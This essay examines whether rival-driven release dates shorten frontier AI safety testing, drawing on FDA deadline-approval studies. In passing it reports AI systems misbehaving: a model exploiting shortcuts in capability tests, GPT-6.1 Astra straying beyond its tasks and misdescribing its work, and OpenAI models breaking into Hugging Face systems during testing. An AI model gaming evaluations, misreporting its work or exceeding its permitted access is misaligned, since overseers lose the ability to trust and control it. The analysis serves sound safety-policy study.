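# Do competitive release deadlines make frontier AI safety testing worse?

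## What safety testing before a model's release involves

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, test each new model before releasing it. In these pre-release evaluations, they look for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone build a biological weapon), bad behaviour (such as deceiving users) and weak safeguards. Suppose a company plans to release a model in six weeks and has promised outside testers four of those weeks. Then a rival launches a better model, so the company moves its release date forward and the testers get one week. The question is whether the released model is more dangerous than it would have been on the original schedule.

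A competitive deadline is a release date that a company sets or brings forward because of what a rival has done or may do. The testing window is the number of days between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release. Some windows last about a week. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they were getting days where they used to get weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access ranging from none before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. Neither source shows that rivals' launches caused the short windows. The suspicion that they might, and that short windows matter, comes partly from medicine, where US drugs approved just before a regulator's deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs.

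### From a trained model to a public one

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Testing can therefore start before training ends, which adds almost no time and is probably the easiest way to protect testing from changes to the release date. However, the checkpoint tested may differ from the model released. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two sets of safeguards), Anthropic took its results from the final version unless it noted otherwise. But several biology and chemistry scores came from an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer can look less able than it is.

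Throughout testing, automated programs give the model fixed lists of tasks and score its answers. These lists can be long. For example, OpenAI reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. Such tasks don't depend on one another, so adding machines shortens the work almost in proportion. A thousand one-hour tasks would take one machine about six weeks and a hundred machines ten hours. A full set of tests probably takes between hours and a few days.

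Reading the results carefully takes time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then read the runs and found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. More staff can share this reading if they know how to recognize a shortcut. Hurried testing can make a model look more capable than it is, as a hurried reading would have done here.

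A low score may only mean that the tester tested the model poorly. Testers try to get a model to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation, by using good prompts, extra training and a suitable "harness", the software that gives the model tools, memory and further attempts after a failure. More computing also helps. In hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raising the amount of text a model could process and write from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI points out that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even that score was a lower bound.

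Building the harness takes trial and error, probably one to several weeks of it for a new kind of model. A second engineer doesn't halve the time, since what to try next depends on what has just failed. A longer testing period can also make up for limited computing. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use. Under a fixed daily cap, a tester with one week can run only a quarter of the tests that four weeks would allow, however many people the tester employs.

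Red teaming is testing by people or programs that try to make the model misbehave or get past its safeguards. The sessions can be short. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to devise ways of resisting engineered pathogens. Although the task was defensive, it showed how much the model added to expert work. Recruiting such people and writing the scoring rules likely takes a week or more beforehand, and judging the answers likely takes a week or more afterward. Additional red teamers can work in parallel, but suitable experts are scarce. Uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help, are slower still, and Anthropic may leave them out for models that don't advance frontier capabilities.

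Outside testers repeat some of this work with their own methods. Charnock and colleagues argue that longer testing windows let them design tests for the particular model, then repeat, adapt and debug them. A tester with only a few days mostly has to run existing tests. Longer windows also take up the developer's staff time for supervision and may disrupt its release schedule. Many outside testers also lack access to the model's internal workings and can only send it questions and read its answers. Extra weeks would not fully make up for that.

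Sometimes outsiders review the developer's work instead of repeating it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such review for gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the major laboratories have the equipment to do the same, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with reviewers over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response to their comments.

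When testers find a problem, the developer has to fix it and test again. Adjusting a filter may take days, and further training may take weeks. More staff and computing power shorten each round, but the rounds run in sequence, so three rounds of five days each take fifteen days. Because fixing and retesting come late, moving the deadline earlier is likely to reduce the time for them most. Developers can also discover problems late in testing. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic disclosed that late in its evaluation it had found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

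The developer reports the tests in a system card, which Anthropic publishes with each release. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long. Staff can draft most of a card while the tests run, so writing it probably adds only days at the end, and more writers can shorten that time.

The launch decision comes next. It may take hours or days, and extra computing power doesn't speed it up. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and a company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision about risk. A company can also limit a release rather than simply approve or reject it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for defensive work, after tests showed how well it could find and exploit software flaws. It had also held a 24-hour review, its first, before letting its own staff use an early version widely.

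### Who tests, and who sets the date

Most of the testing in late 2026 happens inside the companies. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself and also used outside results in its launch decision. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among its outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to place some evaluators inside the company. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider OpenAI's version far short of what it promised.

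These evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment conditional on the result. It also reviews what they publish and requires them to sign confidentiality agreements. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side."

Governments also test models before release, and OpenAI works with both the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026, a US executive order added another route for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and participating developers are then asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners, as the Federation of American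 Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. Because 30 days is a maximum, a three-day review would comply. Outsiders cannot easily check what happens in practice, since the government finished its testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The developer still chooses the release date. The June order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Even so, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request so that officials could assess it, then released it publicly on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the American arrangement a de facto licensing system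 in its title. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit a safety report before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code also asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues observe that it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that OpenAI called off the release because the model strayed outside its assigned tasks and misdescribed its own work. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes cancel a planned release over bad test results, but weaker evidence about how companies behave under pressure from rivals. OpenAI made the decision after a run of embarrassing incidents, and in the same month that its chief executive joined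 other industry leaders in calling for slower development.

### Three links between a rival's launch and harm

The worry in the opening case is really a chain of three claims:

1. Competitive deadlines shorten testing.
2. Shorter testing misses more problems, or finds them too late to fix.
3. The problems left in the model cause harm after release.

The conclusion that competitive deadlines cause harm by cutting testing depends on all of them. The first two are enough for someone who only wants to know whether testing gets worse, but someone writing a rule for public safety also needs the rest.

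Deadlines may not shorten testing. The company in the example might have started testing on an early checkpoint and finished before its rival launched, or its outside testers might get one week regardless of what rivals do. Chan's account suggests the latter, since he attributes short testing windows to the voluntary nature of access, which would limit testers even in a year without competing releases. If so, short windows could be dangerous even if competition doesn't cause them, and reducing competition would not lengthen them.

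Whether a shorter testing window changes the released model depends on which steps the company cuts. If the window shrinks from four weeks to one, but the company would have used the other three weeks to repeat tests that had already given clear answers, the released model is the same. Losing a week of automated tests may also make no difference if the company rents more machines. But if the company skips the last round of fixes, it may leave a known fault in place.

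Testers can also miss a real problem that then hurts nobody. Monitoring after release might catch the misuse, or other public models might already offer the same dangerous ability. Harm can also happen before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable and badly behaved model can do damage during training or internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. A longer testing window might not have prevented this, and a study that counts only harm after release would leave it out.

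A crude formula shows why one broken link is enough:

extra harm = days of testing lost × extra problems left in per lost day × harm per problem

To use invented numbers, if a release loses 15 days of testing, each lost day leads to 0.02 extra problems, and each problem causes 0.5 harmful incidents, the result is 0.15 extra incidents per release. If any of the three numbers is zero, the result is zero. The formula assumes that every lost day adds the same number of problems, which is surely wrong. Confidence in the three links multiplies in the same way, so a reader who is 70% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 34% sure of the whole chain.

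Researchers could compare harm after rushed and unhurried releases without studying each link between deadlines and harm. A difference would be worth knowing about, but a regulator could not tell from it whether more days of testing would have helped, because rushing can cause harm in other ways, such as by leaving the launch team too small to handle the first reports of misuse.

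## What happened to drugs approved close to a deadline

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported that new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the last two months before a deadline later had safety problems several times as often as other new drugs. The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter corrected some of it. Two teams not involved in the dispute have since found a similar but weaker pattern, while economists at the FDA looked for the pattern and didn't find it.

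### The 1992 law and its review clock

Until 1992, the FDA had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. Patients' groups, especially AIDS activists, and drug companies complained that reviews took too long. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies began paying a fee with each application. The FDA spent the money on reviewers and in return agreed to decide faster. The fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians.

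The FDA's deadline for reviewing a drug runs from the day the company submits its application. Under the original law, the agency had 12 months to review a standard drug and six to review a priority drug, meaning one that treats a condition with no satisfactory therapy or improves significantly on existing drugs. In 1997, Congress shortened the standard deadline to ten months and left the priority deadline at six (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008).

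The FDA promised to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications. It faced no legal penalty for a single late decision, but Congress had to renew the agency's power to collect fees every few years and considered its record on deadlines when doing so. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) says the agency stood to lose tens of millions of dollars for staff. It also says that a late drug could no longer count towards the year's target, so reviewers had much less reason to hurry once they had missed the deadline.

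The FDA could meet a deadline without approving the drug. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* describes three letters, one of which the FDA had to send the company by the due date. The letter could approve the drug, refuse it, or call it "approvable" if the company dealt with certain deficiencies. If a company got an "approvable" letter in month ten and approval in month 16, the FDA would have met its deadline, even though the drug reached the market well after it.

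### The 2008 comparison

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied 313 new drugs that the FDA had approved since the deadlines came in. A deadline approval is one given in the last two months before the FDA's deadline, which is month nine or ten for a standard drug with a ten-month limit. Approval was 3.4 times as likely in those two months as at other times. This difference matters because deadlines would be unlikely to affect the quality of the FDA's reviews if they had no effect on their timing.

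The three then looked for safety actions, the formal steps that a regulator or company takes after release because of a safety problem. They counted withdrawals from the market and new black-box warnings, the strongest warnings that the FDA puts on a drug's label. Of the 21 drugs with either event, 14 were deadline approvals, according to KFF Health News' March 2008 summary of the study. The full count looks like this:

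| | Withdrawal or new black-box warning | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline approvals | 14 | 83 | 97 |
| Other approvals | 7 | 209 | 216 |

About 14% of the deadline approvals had a serious problem later, against 3% of the others. Medical researchers often express such a difference as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For a deadline approval, the odds were 14 to 83, or about 0.169. For another approval, they were 7 to 209, or about 0.033. Dividing one by the other gives

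(14 ÷ 83) ÷ (7 ÷ 209) ≈ 5.0

This odds ratio is not adjusted for other differences between the drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn also estimated separate odds ratios of 5.5 for withdrawal and 4.4 for a black-box warning.

Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawal and from 1.2 to 20.5 for a warning. Deadline approvals might have had 30% higher odds of withdrawal or almost 28 times the odds. The intervals are this wide because the comparison is based on 21 drugs, divided between two kinds of event.

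Of the 97 deadline approvals in this sample, 83 had neither a withdrawal nor a new black-box warning. As Carpenter put it, "You can't point to any single case" and say that another two months would have made the difference.

### The FDA's objections and the corrected figures

The FDA objected almost at once. Janet Woodcock, who directed its drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready. FDA officials added that earlier that year they had authorized managers to miss a deadline if necessary, which suggests that the deadlines had previously been more than guidelines.

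The larger dispute was over the data, because the FDA said it couldn't reproduce the study's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in its drug centre, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter's team had counted fewer than a third in that period. The two sides may have been counting from different dates. When a company resubmits an application after an "approvable" letter, the FDA gets a new deadline, so it may count an approval in month 16 as just within the deadline, while a researcher counting from the first submission would call it six months late.

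Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, and two colleagues set out the agency's case in a letter to the journal that July. Carpenter replied with a letter, a 151-page memo and his raw data. He admitted that his team had left out "four or five" black-box warnings and made other mistakes that the FDA had found. He also said that "a whole bunch" of warnings were missing from the FDA's records. The agency did not publicly admit any comparable mistakes. Its spokesperson said only that the agency hadn't yet had a chance to review the new analysis.

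The correction weakened the result but did not eliminate it. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that 15% of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline had a serious problem, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. These percentages correspond to roughly 13 and 11 drugs, which gives a crude odds ratio of about 3.4, down from 5.0 before the correction. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 7.9.

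Because there are so few problem drugs, small errors in the approval dates could change the result. If the FDA had really approved three of those 13 drugs outside the two-month window, moving them to the other group would cut the odds ratio to about 2.0, and its interval would then include 1. If this study were repeated elsewhere, a handful of disputed cases would probably decide the result.

### The 2012 follow-up and the FDA's replies

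Carpenter returned to the question with three political scientists in the 2012 paper. They first examined the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the approval rate among drugs still waiting. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, their approval rate in month six was eight times the rate in month four and nearly 12 times the rate in month eight. There was no such peak before the law.

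Standard drugs offer an even better test, because Congress changed their deadline from 12 months to ten. Approvals peaked in month 12 under the old deadline and in month ten under the new one. That shift is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline, although the drop in approvals after month ten was too small to be statistically significant.

To study safety, Carpenter and colleagues used 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006. Deadline approvals had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors imply intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the larger sample did little to narrow the range. Deadline approvals also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts, which are letters and announcements from the FDA and companies about a drug's risks. They were somewhat more likely to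 have a dosage form discontinued, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Most of the 337 drugs had probably been in the 2008 study too, so this was not an independent replication, and an error or chance pattern in the first sample could have carried over into the second. But the team tried several other statistical methods, including pairing deadline approvals with similar drugs, and never found a significant result in the opposite direction.

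Carpenter and colleagues also asked whether these safety actions reflected real injuries. In reports to the FDA from 1996 to 2006, each safety withdrawal was associated with about 161,000 additional reports involving hospitalization. The researchers did not try to connect deadline approvals directly to injuries, because doctors and manufacturers report only suspected reactions and many reactions go unreported.

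In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out other obvious factors that could explain the link. When they used their own cleaned data and added more factors, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Some of the same economists then ran a separate study using an internal FDA database of 219 drugs that companies had submitted from late November 1997 onward and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*, Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues (2017) found no association between "review time windows" and either event. According to *FDA Officials* (Mezher, 2017), this measure included how close a drug's approval came to the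 FDA's review goal date.

Priority review did predict later boxed warnings. Priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely to receive one, perhaps because doctors and regulators accept more risk when a disease is serious. The economists went too far in concluding that later problems "are not discernible during a pre-marketing review" and so might not be avoidable with the data reviewers have. Their model used things that are easy to count, such as the number of patients in trials, so it can't show what a reviewer with two more months might have noticed while reading the trial results.

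The 2017 study is the best evidence against a deadline effect because its authors worked at the FDA, which knows its own dates better than anyone. But it leaves out drugs submitted in the first five years of the law, when the agency was still adjusting to deadlines, and with about 40 events it could have missed a moderate effect. Its authors were also assessing their own employer's decisions, and Carpenter was defending his own earlier work, so evidence from people outside the dispute is more useful than another study from either side.

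### Close to the deadline, but quick

In a 2017 JAMA study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues tracked 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. The median follow-up was 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals, boxed warnings and FDA safety communications, a broader measure of safety problems than Carpenter's. They found 123 such events affecting 71 drugs, including three withdrawals.

Downing's team called an approval near-deadline if it came within 60 days of the regulatory deadline. According to a BMJ digest of the study, 52 approvals, a little under a quarter, met this definition. These drugs had 1.90 times the rate of safety events of other drugs, with a 95% interval of 1.19 to 3.05. This rate ratio compares the number of events over time and can count several events for one drug, so it isn't directly comparable with Carpenter's odds ratios, but it suggests a smaller effect than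 a fivefold difference.

HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* reports that in the same analysis, however, drugs the FDA approved in under 200 days had 0.46 times the rate of safety events of drugs that took longer. One plausible reason is that reviewers approve a drug quickly when its evidence is clear. A drug could be approved both quickly and near its deadline, such as a priority drug approved on day 175 of a six-month review.

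The ratios multiply in a model like this one, so if the two factors act independently, the priority drug's expected rate is 1.90 × 0.46, or about 0.87 times that of a drug with neither feature. The expected rate for a standard drug approved on day 295 of a ten-month review is 1.90 times that same baseline. Being near a deadline would raise the risk for both drugs, but the drug with the quicker review would still have the better safety record.

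Downing's team and the FDA economists disagreed, even though they studied similar numbers of drugs from overlapping years. This may be partly because they counted different things. The economists looked only at small-molecule drugs and at whether each one ever had a boxed warning or withdrawal. Downing's team also included biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms), milder warnings and repeat events, and a deadline effect might show up mainly in those. One of the results could also be due to chance. Fricker reports on the cancer news site ecancer that Downing's team wanted more research on how rapid and near-deadline approvals relate to safety.

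### Fast reviews are a separate question

The 2008 paper also found no link between the length of a drug's review and its later safety problems. Its finding is about deadlines, so people who cite it as proof that fast reviews are dangerous have misread it. A ten-month review can end right at the deadline for a standard drug but four months late for a priority drug. If deadlines do harm, the harm probably comes from how reviewers finish their work as the date approaches, which the total length of the review would measure poorly.

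A faster review isn't necessarily a worse one. Grabowski and Wang point out that the 1992 law pushed reviewers to finish sooner, which could raise the risk, but also paid for more reviewers, which could lower it. Two people may read an application as carefully in six months as one person does in 12. We can't tell from theory alone whether the law made drugs riskier overall, because that depends on which change had the larger effect.

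Studies of drug review speed have had conflicting results. In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) studied serious adverse reactions, such as those causing death or hospitalization, among drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. After accounting for how widely doctors used each drug, how novel it was and what kind of patients took it, she concluded that there was a trade-off between review speed and safety, but that any added risk had to be weighed against the benefits of getting a drug sooner.

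Grabowski and Wang used similar methods on 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002 and found no association between review time and serious adverse events. In one version of their model, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug per year. They suspected that a few unusual drugs were responsible, and the link disappeared when they measured time on a logarithmic scale. Unusual drugs can distort such results. The abortion pill mifepristone, for example, had many reported reactions for each pill sold. Its approval took 54 months amid a political controversy, so the length of its review is little indication of how carefully anyone studied its safety.

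It isn't clear why Olson got a different answer. Her sample went back to 1990, so it included more of the slow reviews from before the law. That gave her a wider range of speeds to compare, but made it harder to separate the effect of speed from everything else that changed in those years.

Grabowski and Wang found that a drug that went on sale first in the United States had about 20 more serious adverse events a year than one that had already been on sale elsewhere for 12 months. In the second case, regulators could see what had happened to foreign patients, and careful reading before approval would not have given them quite the same information.

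Other researchers compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Berndt and colleagues (2005), whose work Grabowski and Wang summarize, found that average review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002 and credited the law with about two-thirds of the drop. The share of drugs withdrawn from the market did not change. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues found no significant difference in black-box warnings either. But BioPharma Dive describes a later *Health Affairs* article that found more warnings and withdrawals among drugs approved after the law.

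These before-and-after studies could easily miss even a large deadline effect. Suppose Carpenter's corrected figures are right, and deadlines raised the risk of a serious problem from 5% to 15% for the drugs they rushed. Only 88 of the 314 drugs were rushed, so the rate for all drugs would rise only to about 7.8%. A researcher who compared 314 drugs from before the law with 314 from after it would miss that difference more than half the time. Berndt's result therefore doesn't contradict Carpenter's, but it does count against the stronger claim that the 1992 law made new drugs in general much more dangerous.

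### Deadlines that nobody imposed

All the studies of the FDA's official deadlines face the problem of deciding which approvals were close to one. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided it by using calendar dates instead. They suspected that regulators try to finish pending decisions before the end of a month, the end of the year or a major holiday, even when no rule requires it. They collected 3,312 US drug applications and 4,871 approvals from Europe, China, Japan and South Korea, going back to 1980.

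December accounted for 15% of US approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. They did not surge before either holiday in countries that don't celebrate it. An official yearly quota is unlikely to explain the December increase, at least in the US, because the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

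Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, in both the US and the European Union. For approvals in the last ten days of a month, the increase was about 24% in the US but only 8% in the EU. The US estimate for December and the EU estimate for month-ends are less certain, because both just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance with the fullest set of controls.

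The pattern was stronger in years when regulators were busier in December. When December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reported adverse effects in the US. This is what we would expect if hurry were the cause, and Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December drugs were more novel than others.

This is useful support for Carpenter because it doesn't depend on his dates or the FDA's. It suggests a smaller effect, though a 20% rise in reported reactions and a tripling of the odds of a serious warning measure different things. A popular drug can collect many reports because many people take it, but the increase remained in the US data after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for this.

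They also made a rough estimate of the extra deaths. The US and EU together approved about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug approved in another month had about 1,200 reported adverse effects. A 20% increase across those 77 drugs comes to roughly 18,500 extra reports a year. About 7.6% of US reports involved a death, which gives 1,400 deaths. Under other assumptions, the figure rose to 9,000. The calculation assumes that the drug caused the death in every extra report of one, which the reporting systems can't establish.

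None of these studies measured how much patients benefited from getting drugs sooner, so they can show that hurried approvals were riskier but not that the FDA should have waited. Cohen and colleagues note that if regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried approval could do more good than harm, even with the additional adverse reactions. Carpenter and colleagues likewise allowed that the official deadlines may have been worthwhile overall.

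## How far the drug findings apply to AI releases

The drug studies apply to AI only if the cause of the riskier deadline approvals is also present when a company hurries a model to market. Researchers haven't settled on the cause. The deadline may have forced reviewers to decide while they still had doubts, hard cases may have piled up at the deadline, or reviewers may have taken less care over the warnings and conditions that go with an approval. Any of these could lead to the same number of withdrawals and black-box warnings, but if hard cases were the cause, more time might not have helped.

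### Why deadline approvals might be riskier

A reviewer who is still unsure about a drug in month ten can miss the deadline, which everyone will see at once, or decide on time and risk a mistake that may take years to come to light. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that this imbalance outweighed the FDA's concern for its long-term reputation. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that the main penalty for lateness was criticism from investors, analysts and patients' groups. In a mathematical model he built with Justin Grimmer, doubling the penalty could more than quadruple the error.

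Reviewers could also meet a deadline by rejecting the drug, so hurry alone doesn't explain why they would err towards approval. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agency gets credit for the drugs it approves but not for the harm it prevents, because nobody sees the injuries that a rejected drug would have caused. Similarly, an AI company notices lost customers within weeks but may never learn that its model helped someone commit a crime. If forced decisions cause later problems, models released in a hurry should have trouble with faults that testers had noticed but not resolved, and a few more weeks of work should help.

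A deadline forces a decision only if people would otherwise have taken longer. Carpenter and colleagues compare it to a dean's limit of 30 minutes per term paper, which changes nothing for a professor who already spent 15 minutes on each.

Drugs approved at the deadline could have worse safety records even if nobody hurried. If reviewers approve the easy drugs early, the difficult ones are still waiting when the deadline arrives, so the drugs approved then would be riskier to begin with. The JAMA study's finding that quickly approved drugs had fewer safety problems fits this explanation.

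Cohen and colleagues checked whether hard cases piled up in December and found no sign that they did. Drugs approved in December had not been under review unusually long, which they would have been if agencies were saving hard cases for the end of the year. Companies also didn't seem to be timing their weakest applications for a hurried December review, since US drugs whose reviews were due to end that month had no more reported adverse effects than others. But a drug that is neither novel nor slow to review can still be hard to judge, perhaps because of one ambiguous liver result, and approval data would not show that.

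In some kinds of work, hard cases are more common near deadlines. Balasubramanian, Lee and Sivadasan (2018), in *Deadlines, Workflows, Task Sorting, and Work Quality*, found that patent applicants file more applications around the ends of months, and that these applications are more complex than others and contain poorer work. Hurry and hard cases can therefore both be present, so a researcher who finds evidence of hurry still has to check for hard cases.

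The equivalent in AI would be companies rushing their strongest models the most, because those win the most customers. A stronger model can do more damage however long companies test it, so rushed releases would have worse records even if rushing did no harm.

The remaining explanation concerns the terms of approval, which include the dose, permitted uses and warnings set by the regulator. Staff usually settle the label near the end of a review. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2003 government survey in which FDA staff worried about having too little time at this stage, and the inspectors who ran it were concerned that reviewers were hurrying to finish the labels.

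Once the FDA had deadlines, it also sent fewer drugs to its advisory committees, the panels of outside experts who often discuss the label. Drugs approved just before a deadline seemed less likely than others to go to a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. Carpenter and colleagues offer all this as a plausible but untested mechanism. It would explain later black-box warnings better than withdrawals, because a drug that is too dangerous to sell would have to be withdrawn even if it had a better label.

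An AI model's filters, usage limits and access rules are the equivalent of a drug's label. If hurry mainly affects these safeguards, a rushed launch should lead to a burst of early corrections, such as stricter filters or narrower access. Reserving the last few days before launch for work on safeguards might then help more than adding a month of capability tests.

### Drug reviews and model launches compared

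The table below compares the two kinds of decision. Its figure for new drugs comes from *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024). The figure for AI is a rough guess.

| | New drug | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the date? | Congress and the FDA | The developer |
| Do reviewers or testers know it in advance? | Yes, from the day of the application | Often, but a rival's launch can change it overnight |
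| Does the decider profit from release? | No, the company pays the fee either way | Yes |
| Can anyone fix the product afterwards? | The label can change and sales can stop, often years later | A hosted model can change within days, but nobody can recall a downloaded one |
| How many cases are there? | About 45 a year since 2012 | Perhaps a few dozen a year |
| What evidence exists when the clock starts? | Completed clinical trials | Early test results at most |

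The last row matters most because a drug company finishes its main human trials before it applies for approval, so the FDA's deadline doesn't shorten them. Cohen and colleagues note that human trials typically last five to ten years and involve thousands of patients. The application can run to 100,000 pages, and a reviewer short of time may read it less carefully and miss a warning sign. But when an AI company brings a launch forward by three weeks, it may lose tests that nobody has run yet, and a result that would have contained a warning sign might never be produced.

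A lost day might therefore do more damage in AI than in medicine, since even a careful reader can't find the result of a test that was never run. But AI developers can make up for some lost days by using more computing power, which a drug company can't do with a trial that has to follow patients for a year. They can also continue testing after launch. People read and interpret AI test results late in the process, so an earlier release date can cut into that work as well as the tests. It isn't clear whether the overall effect of hurry would be larger or smaller in AI than in medicine.

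A different problem is that AI developers control their release dates. FDA reviewers can't move their deadlines, which depend on the day a company applies, but an AI developer that gets alarming results can call off the launch. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra. Hurried releases will therefore tend to be of models that looked safe in early tests, which could make them appear less dangerous than they would be if companies had to keep to their dates.

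A tight deadline probably does more harm when it is unexpected. An FDA reviewer with ten months can plan the work in advance, whereas a tester whose four weeks are suddenly cut to one has to abandon work in progress. AI companies also have a financial reason to release, because they earn nothing from a model they withhold, while the FDA gets its fee whether or not it approves the drug. A company does have more to lose from a bad product than an individual reviewer does, but it may worry more immediately about a rival's successful launch.

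If a company can correct a hosted model in two days, a fault may hurt fewer people than a dangerous drug that stays on sale for years, though a model can reach millions of users on its first day. Companies also make more corrections when faults are easy to fix, including many for trivial faults. An AI company might make more safety corrections in a month than a drug gets in its lifetime, so counts of AI corrections and drug corrections don't measure the same thing.

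There are also fewer AI releases to study than drugs. If companies released 30 frontier models a year, it would take more than ten years to match the 314 drugs in Carpenter's corrected comparison. Many of those models would be updates of earlier ones, and versions that share a fault can't be counted as independent cases.

### Races to publish protein structures

Some scientists gather their own evidence, choose when to publish and worry that a rival will publish first. In these respects they resemble AI companies more than the FDA does. Hill and Stein (2025) studied one such group in *Race to the Bottom*, biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and fit a model of the protein's atoms to the resulting pattern. They can get better data by spending longer on the crystals and a better model by spending longer on the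 fit. Publishing first brings more credit, but stopping early can lower the quality of both the data and the model.

Hill and Stein describe the choice with a formula. A scientist who works on a project for a time *m* can expect a reward of

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [π × a + (1 − π) × b]

Here P is the project's potential importance, Q(m) is the quality of the work after time m, and π is the chance of finishing first. The shares of credit for finishing first and second are *a* and *b*, and e^(−rm) discounts later rewards. Working longer raises Q but lowers π.

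As an invented example, suppose P is 100, the winner gets full credit, the runner-up gets 40% and delay has no other downside. If the scientist publishes now, quality is 0.7 and her chance of being first is 80%, so her expected reward is 70 × 0.88, or about 62. If she waits two months, quality rises to 0.8 but her chance of being first falls to 50%, so her expected reward is 80 × 0.70, or 56. She should publish now. With no rival, she would wait, because 80 is more than 70. She would also wait if the runner-up got 80% of the credit, because her expected reward would be about 67 for publishing now and 72 for waiting.

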